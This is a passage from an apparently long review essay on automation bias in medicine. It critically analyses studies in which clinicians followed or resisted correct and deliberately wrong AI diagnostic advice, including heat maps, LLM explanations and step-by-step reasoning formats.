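Clinicians may also fail to recognise that the system misled them. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 randomized crossover study in which AI improved accuracy overall, but nearly half of the errors clinicians made with its help were associated with automation bias. In interviews, all the clinicians spoke well of their performance with the AI and denied that it had misled them. People who follow a wrong suggestion may remember only that they agreed with it.

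### The authority of a large dataset

A doctor may have some trust in a system before she first uses it. Knowing that developers trained it on more cases than she will see in her whole career can be enough to make her hesitate to overrule it, because she may feel that her own experience counts for less.

Her deference is partly reasonable. A system trained on more examples is often more accurate, and Janhonen and colleagues say AI's primary strength is processing data on a scale no person could manage by hand. But the size of a dataset is a poor guide to how many of its patients resembled the one in front of her. An enormous dataset can still contain very few patients from the subgroup where the tool is right 60% of the time. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, cite research in which AI tools increased underdiagnosis in female and minority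 patients because developers had trained most diagnostic models on mostly male, white samples.

A system's authority also makes checking its answers seem pointless. If a doctor cannot tell how a system reached its answer, she may conclude that it detected something she could not, and a fluent explanation can strengthen that impression. Janhonen and colleagues argue that when nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation in a clinically reasonable time, the tool is replacing the doctor's decision, regardless of how its vendor describes it.

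### Nurses who accepted advice they did not trust

If trust drives reliance in this way, people who see a system fail repeatedly should trust it less and follow it less. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested this fairly directly in a pilot, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 vignettes, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. For each vignette, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated it from 1 to 7 on three scales, which the researchers averaged into a trust score. Participants then learned whether the recommendation was right, and gained or lost ten points.

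The researchers deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong, starting with the fifth. Average trust fell sharply at the fifth vignette, from 5.38 to 3.56 in one of the two sets of cases. Participants gave their ratings before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, so something about the advice itself had made them suspicious. Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted it.

Across the study, trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones after adjustment for other factors, but participants still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They rejected 112 of the 680 right ones, including 26 cases in which they ran out of time without recording an answer. Overall, they made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with the 52% they would have achieved by rejecting every recommendation.

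Choudhury and colleagues caution that readers cannot tell from average ratings whether any particular nurse recognised an error before accepting it. Low trust and acceptance can also occur together because the trust score had many possible values while the decision had only two. A nurse who half trusts a diagnosis and has no better one in mind may well accept it.

The 50% figure measures overreliance only in the loose sense, because the researchers never asked for participants' own diagnoses. The task was also outside the usual role of most of the nurses, since nurses assess and monitor patients but seldom make the formal diagnosis.

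The result is still hard to explain as inattention caused by a reliable record, because the AI was wrong more than half the time, participants received feedback after every case, and they had no other task to do. Verification complexity fits better, because a short vignette gives a nurse few ways to check a diagnosis. In an exploratory analysis, participants' trust differed less between right and wrong recommendations on cases they found difficult, as expected if they struggled to check them.

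### Confidence in the autism study

Leroy and colleagues tested a tool that marks sentences in a child's medical record that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, counts the matches and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real, anonymised cases, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Their decisions were right 62.5% of the time when the tool's suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong.

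People were no less confident when the tool was wrong than when it was correct. On a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), their confidence averaged 1.40 when it was wrong and 1.31 when it was correct, a difference small enough to be chance. Confidence averaged 1.09 without the tool, so the tool may have made people more confident in general, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The tool did not make them more accurate overall. With it, 57% of decisions were right, compared with 67% without it, but this difference was also not significant.

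The 40.0% figure comes from four right decisions out of ten, all from two cases. In one of these, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. Two of six participants got this case right when the tool wrongly suggested no autism, and three of six did without the tool. Leroy and colleagues describe the overall gap between 62.5% and 40.0% as characteristic of automation bias, but it was not statistically significant, and the two cases may have been harder.

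The study's most striking result is the difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians. When the tool was wrong, trainees were right in none of four decisions and fully trained clinicians in four of six. When it was correct, trainees were right in 11 of 16 decisions and fully trained clinicians in nine of 16. This difference in pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but trainees made only four decisions when the tool was wrong. That is a good reason to run a larger study, but too little evidence to establish that training protects clinicians from the tool's errors.

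The tool's design also makes some errors easier to check for than others. A clinician can judge a marked sentence in seconds, but she has to read the whole record to find an important sentence the tool failed to mark.

### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

The largest of the three studies found the opposite problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin-lesion images. Each dermatologist rated the lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate, made it wrong on five of the 24 cases, and gave no feedback until the end.

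The dermatologists rarely changed their answers to match the AI's. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, a RAIR of 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 85.6%. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. Copying the AI every time would have raised it to 79%. They rejected 1,245 corrections and gave up 82 right answers, so underreliance led to 15 times as many wrong final answers as overreliance did.

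The RSR is high mostly because the dermatologists seldom changed their answers. When the AI disagreed, they gave up 14% of their right answers and only 10% of their wrong ones. Küper and colleagues report that participants relied very slightly more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, and on average moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's advice in both cases.

The scoring may have exaggerated the losses and hidden some of the gains, because positions in the middle of the 100-point scale counted as wrong. A dermatologist who correctly placed a benign lesion at 35 and moved to 45 after bad advice went from right to wrong, while one who started at 65 and moved to 45 after good advice was still marked wrong.

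Dermatologists who trusted the system more accepted more of its corrections but also abandoned more of their own correct answers. Those with more experience trusted and relied on it less, but years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

### Why the results differ

The dermatologists were given a much better AI than the nurses were, and relied on it far less. Accuracy alone therefore cannot explain how much people rely on a system. Choudhury and colleagues point to differences in the participants and the task. Dermatologists judge skin lesions for a living, while most of the nurses were assessing diagnoses they would not normally make. People who know little about a task have less basis for questioning a system's answers. In Küper's earlier study, members of the public using an AI to assign paintings to art periods also followed it more readily than the dermatologists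 followed theirs.

Specialty cannot be the full explanation either, because the dermatology physicians who used CORA accepted 64% of its corrections. They could read the passages behind its answers, whereas Küper's participants saw only the position of a slider, which showed that the AI disagreed but not why.

The way each group made its decisions probably mattered as well. The dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and could keep it by doing nothing. The nurses started with the AI's answer and had to accept or reject it. This may have made the dermatologists look more self-reliant, and the nurses more compliant, than they would be in practice.

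Underreliance also occurs in real emergencies. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a tool that listens to emergency calls and alerts dispatchers to a suspected cardiac arrest. It detected more arrests than dispatchers did, and faster, but in a randomized trial its alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers recognised. Nobody studied why dispatchers seemed to disregard it. Hildt suggests poor training, lack of trust, the absence of any explanation and the tool's many false alerts. The false alerts are a plausible reason, since dispatchers can learn from an ambulance crew that an alert was false.

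We can't learn much from the three experiments about what happens after months of use. Participants saw between four and 24 cases each and did not have to run a ward at the same time, so the conditions that Parasuraman and Manzey describe did not develop. A proper test would follow clinicians who use a tool alongside their other work and track over months how often they open the evidence behind its output.

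## What happens when the advice is wrong

It is hard to learn from ordinary practice what clinicians do when AI advice is wrong, because an accurate system makes few errors and many of them are never discovered. Researchers therefore run planted-error experiments, in which they insert known mistakes into AI advice and measure how many participants follow them.

### What to compare with

The measured harm from wrong advice depends heavily on what the control group receives. Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right when they work alone, 85% when an AI gives them correct advice and 60% when it gives them wrong advice. If researchers plant errors in half the cases, the doctors will get 72.5% right overall. That is 2.5 percentage points higher than doctors with no AI, so the errors appear to do no harm, because the correct advice more than makes up for the wrong advice. But it is 12.5 points lower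 than doctors who had the same AI without the planted errors.

To isolate the effect of the errors, researchers have to give the control group AI advice too. Both groups then have the same tool, the same cases and the same freedom to ignore the advice, so the errors are the only difference between them.

But this comparison overstates overreliance. Within the flawed cases, the gap between the groups is 25 points (85% against 60%). Wrong advice lowered doctors' scores only 10 points below what they could have achieved alone. The other 15 points come from help that only the control group received. To separate the two effects, researchers need a third group that works alone, or a first answer from each participant before the advice appears.

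### The trial of wrong ChatGPT advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a planted-error experiment in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional resources and, if they wished, diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which is weaker than some models released since.

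Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's unmodified suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six vignettes. NEJM Clinician describes these errors as clinically significant.

The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score, described in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, named the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. They earned points for each part, with partial credit for answers that were reasonable but not the best. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The secondary outcome was the score for the top diagnosis alone.

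| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures come from the preprint. The unadjusted gaps are somewhat smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points. With only 22 people in each group, chance can easily make one group stronger than the other. This is a reason to adjust the results, but also not to rely on their exact size.

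The overall difference of 14 points probably understates the effect of reading a wrong suggestion, because it averages over all six vignettes and only three contained a planted error. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the gap there was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group did so. If those who didn't consult it were unaffected, the gap among those who did would be about 40 points in the flawed vignettes. This estimate is rough, since people who choose to consult an AI may differ from people who don't.

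Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7). One would expect this if some physicians spotted the errors and did well while others followed them and did badly.

The 14-point drop is relative to physicians who were assisted by the same model with its errors left out. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, incorrectly describes it as "relative to unassisted physicians". Like the thought experiment above, the trial combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Nobody in the trial worked without access to AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians who received flawed advice would have done better alone. Some of them might have failed the same vignettes anyway.

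The trial cannot show whether training works. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. The course may have done nothing, or it may have halved a much larger effect. The trial does show that physicians were still open to serious errors after 20 hours of instruction, including instruction in how to evaluate AI output. The same group has since tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

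### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source, not a bias specific to automation. A physician who heard the same mistaken diagnosis from a senior colleague might have done just as badly, and the trial had no group that received the errors from a person.

An experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) comes close to supplying that group. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) explain in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* that people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told participants that some of it came from an AI. Accuracy was significantly worse when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. Sánchez reports that the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, and suggests that the problem lies in how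 clinicians take advice when they are uncertain.

This partly supports the objection. If doctors deferred to advice because it came from a machine, wrong advice should have done more harm when it was labelled as AI, and it did not. The Qazi trial therefore cannot prove the "automation bias" named in its title.

But Gaube and colleagues tested only the effect of the label. People had written the advice under both labels, so the experiment could not show whether an LLM's wrong answers are more persuasive than a person's. It also could not reproduce the effect of working for months with a tool that is nearly always right. Roy and colleagues describe the wider research on whether the source of advice matters as unsettled. Some studies suggest that people rely more on algorithms than on other people, and others that people are less forgiving when an algorithm errs. Roy and colleagues cite a study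 by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts with identical error rates.

Accuracy scores also can't settle the dispute, because they don't show whether people looked for information, and automation bias is a shortcut that replaces that search. To detect it, researchers have to track what people look up, as Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera did when they timed how long participants read drug references. A version of the Qazi trial could track this too and add a third group that received the flawed suggestions under a consultant's name. If physicians checked the consultant's suggestions as little as they checked ChatGPT's, Zwaan and her colleagues would be right.

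A fall in accuracy after wrong advice does not prove bias, because it can be reasonable to follow a usually reliable colleague, textbook or machine even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

Sending a patient home with the wrong diagnosis is just as harmful when a human consultant could have caused the same mistake. A doctor can also rely too much on an AI system even if she would have trusted a person just as much. When a widely used AI system is wrong about a condition, it can mislead doctors in every hospital that has it, whereas a consultant with the same misunderstanding misleads only the doctors who ask him. Experiments with labels cannot capture this difference in reach.

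### Radiologists and the wrong mammogram ratings

The most often quoted figures on the damage done by wrong advice come from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had made them up. Sánchez recounts that the suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the following 40 were wrong.

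When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among moderately experienced radiologists it fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and among very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These numbers are alarming, but the higher figure in each pair is how often radiologists were right with correct suggestions, not how often they were right without help. The three groups scored almost the same with correct suggestions, although one would expect very experienced radiologists to do better. Correct suggestions may have raised the inexperienced radiologists' scores to match those of the very experienced. If so, some inexperienced radiologists could not have rated the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, and following the wrong suggestion did not make them less accurate.

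A later study allows a rough check on how much this matters, because its participants saw every image both with and without advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman and colleagues showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students. Participants classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or holding fluid without acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had invented these probabilities and set them to favour the wrong diagnosis for three images.

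With the advice, participants were right 83% of the time when the AI was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. That gap of 58 points is nearly as large as the one among inexperienced radiologists. But it has three sources:

- The three images with wrong advice were harder to begin with. Without AI, participants got 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the others, a difference of 26 points.
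- Correct advice raised accuracy on the other 18 images from 67% to 83%, or 16 points.
- Wrong advice lowered accuracy on the three hard images from 41% to 25%, also 16 points.

Wrong advice accounts for only the last 16 points, a little over a quarter of the total. The proportions could be quite different for mammograms, where the wrong suggestions may have been given on easier cases. Still, the example shows why the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% should not be quoted as the number of correct ratings lost to bad suggestions.

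Participants in the eardrum study also sometimes changed their minds for no obvious reason. When they were right the first time and the AI agreed with them, they still switched to a wrong answer in 284 of 3,132 decisions (9%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 174 of 322 decisions (54%). The wrong advice probably caused most of the difference, though answers to hard images are less stable anyway. The dermatologists who rarely changed their minds gave up 14% of their right answers after wrong advice.

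### Whether experience protects

The mammography results suggest that experience partly protects against wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists correctly rated 45.5% of the cases in which the AI's advice was misleading, more than twice the share among inexperienced ones. Without their unaided ratings, however, it is unclear whether they were better at resisting bad advice or better at reading mammograms.

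Hedman and colleagues reported that their most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". Their own figures for the three misleading images contradict this:

| Clinical experience | Right without AI | Right with wrong AI advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | −18 points |
| 5 years or less | 40% | 24% | −16 points |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | −15 points |
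| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | −20 points |

The most experienced physicians lost more points than any other group. They finished ahead only because they had started further ahead.

The claim that the most experienced physicians were not misled seems to rest on their automation-bias ratio of 0.9. Yet at that ratio they still abandoned a little under half of their right answers when the AI was wrong, compared with almost 60% among the students. The difference is some sign that they resisted wrong advice better, but it comes from only about 57 decisions by these physicians and 77 by the students, so chance could explain it. The result also depends on just three photographs, one of them of a severely deformed eardrum.

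*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) offers slightly better evidence that experience helps people resist wrong advice. The researchers did not need to plant errors, because their AI was right on only 12 of the 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands that they took from a hospital's files, though it had performed well on images like those it was trained on. They assigned three of these examinations to each of 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for signs of injury or disease, first alone and then with the AI's help. That help ended with a verdict and a percentage for how confident the system was.

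When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and qualified radiographers' fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, both groups gained about the same amount, 13.0 points for students and 14.7 for radiographers. Students reported changing their minds after the AI's advice in 32.7% of responses, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. The radiographers therefore seem to have been better at judging when to change their answers.

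Those figures are uncertain because the final accuracy with wrong advice is based on only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. Rainey and colleagues also measured unaided accuracy one image at a time, but asked for the final decision after participants had seen every image in the examination. Seeing the other views should have improved accuracy, so the AI's errors may have lowered it more than the figures show.

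A clinician's experience can protect a patient from an AI's errors only where the clinician and the AI make different mistakes. The radiographers were better placed to catch errors than the physicians looking at eardrums. The AI they used failed on images that people found relatively easy: on their own, participants had been right 62% of the time on the examinations it got wrong, compared with 49% on those it got right. In the eardrum study, the AI failed on the hardest images, where even the most experienced physicians had little basis for correcting it.

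Skilled people may also lose more accuracy. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious areas on images. The technology lowered the proportion of cancers found by 14.5 percentage points among the six readers who were best at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and raised it by 1.6 points among the worst. This fits the eardrum results, where the physicians with the most right answers lost the most. A hospital that looked only at the average for all its readers could miss the decline among its best ones.

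The evidence supports giving hard cases to experienced clinicians, because they are right more often with or without AI, but it does not support relying on them to catch the AI's errors.

### From experiment to ward

Planted-error experiments can show that wrong advice changes decisions, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens to patients. Errors are far more common in these experiments than in a system a hospital would have good reason to buy. In the Pakistan experiment, physicians who received planted errors got wrong advice in three of six vignettes. In the mammography experiment, the advice was wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use.

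As with CORA, relying on the AI can help or harm depending on how often it is wrong. In the eardrum study, correct advice raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by the same amount. The advice was right on 18 of 21 images, so overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. If the AI had been wrong half the time and participants had responded the same way, the gains and losses would have cancelled out.

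Clinicians would probably react differently in practice. People who see one error after another may become suspicious, as the nurses reading the AI diagnoses did, so an experiment with many errors could underestimate how readily clinicians follow a rare one. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment had the opposite effect, because they gave radiologists a reason to trust the system before it began making errors.

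The kind of error matters too. When researchers write mistakes by hand, they choose how subtle to make them, and a study's results partly reflect that choice. An LLM's own mistakes may be harder to spot, because the supporting argument can come from the same misunderstanding as the diagnosis, or easier, if the answer contradicts itself. The radiography study is more realistic in this respect. Its AI gave the wrong verdict on one examination with an abnormality with 99.3% confidence, which a researcher might have rejected as unfair.

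A radiologist's ratings in an experiment affect no patient, so she has less reason to spend another minute on a difficult image. But she also has no waiting list, ringing telephone or fear of a lawsuit, so it isn't obvious whether she is more or less careful than she would be at work.

Most participants also had little evidence of their own. The Swedish physicians saw each eardrum on a large screen for 30 seconds, with the same short case history of an 18-month-old boy with earache and a cold. They could not test whether the eardrum moved, which is one of the best ways to detect fluid behind it. Over 40% of the people in the radiography study took part on a mobile phone. A participant with so little independent evidence has few grounds for rejecting the AI's answer and may reasonably give it more weight than they would in a clinic.

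Written vignettes can make wrong advice easier to catch than it is in practice, because the relevant findings are already on the page. A doctor who doubts a suggestion can check it in a minute or two, whereas on a ward she may have to gather the findings first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of LLM support have used fixed vignettes or structured tasks. In a real consultation, the doctor is still asking questions when the advice arrives, so a wrong suggestion can affect which questions she asks, and she may never collect the finding that would have shown it was wrong.

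These experiments also end when the participant gives an answer. On a ward, a pharmacist or a later test might catch the error, or the error might reach the patient because everyone who handled the case later assumed the doctor had checked.

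## Explanations, confidence and visible reasoning

A clinician who receives only a diagnosis and a percentage from an AI system has little basis for deciding whether to believe it. Many developers therefore add an explanation, such as a map of the areas on an X-ray that influenced the prediction, or a paragraph of reasons. They hope that a clinician who sees why a system reached its answer will catch its errors. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

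### What an explanation has to do

An explanation can help a doctor catch an AI's errors only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 patients, and its explanation seems sound for 72 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. An answer whose explanation seems sound then has an 82% chance of being right (72 of 88), barely more than the 80% chance without the explanation. If the explanation seemed sound for only four of the 20 wrong answers, that chance would be 95% (72 of 76). Poor explanations would also show the doctor which patients to recheck, because two-thirds of the answers that came with them would be wrong (16 of 24).

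The explanation must also take less work to check than the case itself. If an AI advises against a drug because the patient has asthma, a doctor can check the record for asthma in seconds. But if it rules out a clot because nothing in the history suggests one, she has to read the whole history.

A confidence score is the quickest explanation to read, but it can stay high when the system is wrong, as it did in the radiography study. Citations take longer to check and can make a wrong answer look well supported, as they did with CORA.

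### Heat maps that pointed to the wrong place

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice an AI model's errors. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

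The Hospitalist reports that participants judged two vignettes without AI predictions and then six with them. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, adds that three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers had trained the biased models to make particular mistakes, such as predicting a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. They randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heat map of the X-ray areas behind each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction.

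AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% |
| Standard AI, prediction only | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with heat map | 77.4% |
| Biased AI, prediction only | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with heat map | 63.9% |

The heat maps recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 percentage points that clinicians lost to the biased predictions, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The loss was measured against clinicians working alone, so missed good advice doesn't inflate it, though it may have in the mammogram study. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

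The maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faulty explanations obvious and expected participants to notice them.

The maps did look different when the model was wrong, and a clinician could check one at a glance, but the clinicians may not have understood what the maps meant. A computer scientist would see a bright patch over bone as a sign that the model is using age as a shortcut. A physician might take it for a vague pointer, or ignore it and read the X-ray as usual. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. For an explanation to be useful, its reader must therefore also know what a bad one looks like.

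### Reasons in plain language

Text needs less interpretation than a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Each person judged 12 photographs of skin conditions with help from an AI that gave a diagnosis and its confidence. Some participants saw only this output, while others also saw a heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by an LLM.

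The lay participants had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The AI was right on ten of each person's 12 images and raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because they recognised more of the harmless moles. The effect depended on the explanation:

| What lay participants saw | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
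| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The LLM explanation has the best average, but only because the AI was usually right. In every row, the loss from wrong advice is between 1.5 and 1.7 times the gain from right advice. The LLM explanations made people follow the AI more without making them better at choosing when to follow it. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the LLM explanations would do worse than a bare diagnosis once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The size of the extra harm from wrong advice is uncertain. After adjustment, the loss from wrong advice was 4.8 points larger with the LLM explanations than with the bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

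The quality of the text mattered surprisingly little. Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the AI was right, lay participants gained about 12 points more from poor LLM explanations than from poor heat maps. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that LLM text made them more confident in their wrong answers.

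Much of this probably follows from how the researchers produced the text. A separate image classifier made each diagnosis. The researchers gave the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, an early multimodal LLM, and told it to list only the reasons for that diagnosis. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. GPT-4V had no way to disagree with the classifier, so its text supported wrong diagnoses in much the same way as right ones. An LLM that explained its own diagnosis and could express doubt might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

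### Did the physicians resist?

The primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the condition from a photograph, with no list of options and no patient history, though they could give three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised that by 21.5 percentage points on average. Physicians gained most from seeing the diagnosis alone (25.8 points) and least from the LLM explanations (17.7 points), but chance could easily account for the difference.

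Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall". The likely mechanism, described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, is that a physician checks an explanation against what she already knows, while a lay reader may treat the explanation itself as evidence. This is plausible and fits the idea that the reader must know what a bad explanation looks like.

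But the experiment was a poor test of whether physicians resist wrong advice, because they had so few right answers to lose. If they had been as accurate on the images that the AI got wrong as on the others, giving up every right answer would have lowered their score by only 11.5 points. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed the score, although a patient might have received a different wrong treatment.

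When medical students did the same task, Xu and colleagues found that about 7 percentage points more of them were "deferential", meaning that they were right on some images where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong. This definition does not distinguish deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of misjudging both images that the AI got wrong, and so of looking deferential. The measure works better for the lay participants, who were right about 70% of the time on their own.

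Xu and colleagues had some participants answer before seeing the AI's advice and others answer with the advice already in view. When the advice came first, the share of deferential physicians rose by 19.0 percentage points among those who saw LLM explanations, more than with any other format. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of format and order, or about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to three or four people. Among the public, the average increase was 8.4 percentage points and not statistically significant. Order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

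The LLM explanations did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with LLM explanations and 0.08 with no AI. This held even when the AI was wrong, while other explanations weakened the link. Physicians who feel unsure when they are wrong are more likely to ask a colleague or order a test, though the experiment allowed neither.

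Showing advice early may also help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they came before a first hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Whether clinicians should commit to an answer first therefore depends on how much good advice they would ignore after doing so.

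### A list or a line of reasoning

In their own experiment, published in 2026, Spitzer and colleagues tested how an LLM should present its reasons. The 101 US radiologists they recruited, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without an LLM or to see GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

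| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no LLM | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect GPT-4 explanations. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Step-by-step reasoning also outperformed the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7.

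Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot and override errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses when given step-by-step reasoning and between 25.0% and 30.6% when given a plain diagnosis, so the reasoning did not help them catch more errors. They also followed right diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) as when it was correct (90.8%). If they had checked the reasoning closely, its errors would probably have led some of them to reject the diagnosis.

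Part of the gain came from better answers. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15, and that one extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points by which step-by-step reasoning beat the plain diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. On those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis. The researchers note that this comparison excludes the cases where the format made the most difference to GPT-4's answer. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning.

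The list seems to have seriously misled radiologists when its first entry was wrong. In one case, a woman had masses in her liver and in an eye that had been blind for years. The step-by-step output correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. The list of five diagnoses put metastatic carcinoma first and left out melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can seem complete, so a radiologist chooses among them instead of thinking of a sixth.

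This explanation is plausible, but the formats failed on different cases. The list's first entry was wrong on seven cases, the plain diagnosis on five and the step-by-step answer on four, and some of the list's mistakes may have been more believable. The researchers also counted any answer that matched GPT-4's as following it, so some radiologists may have made the same mistake on their own.

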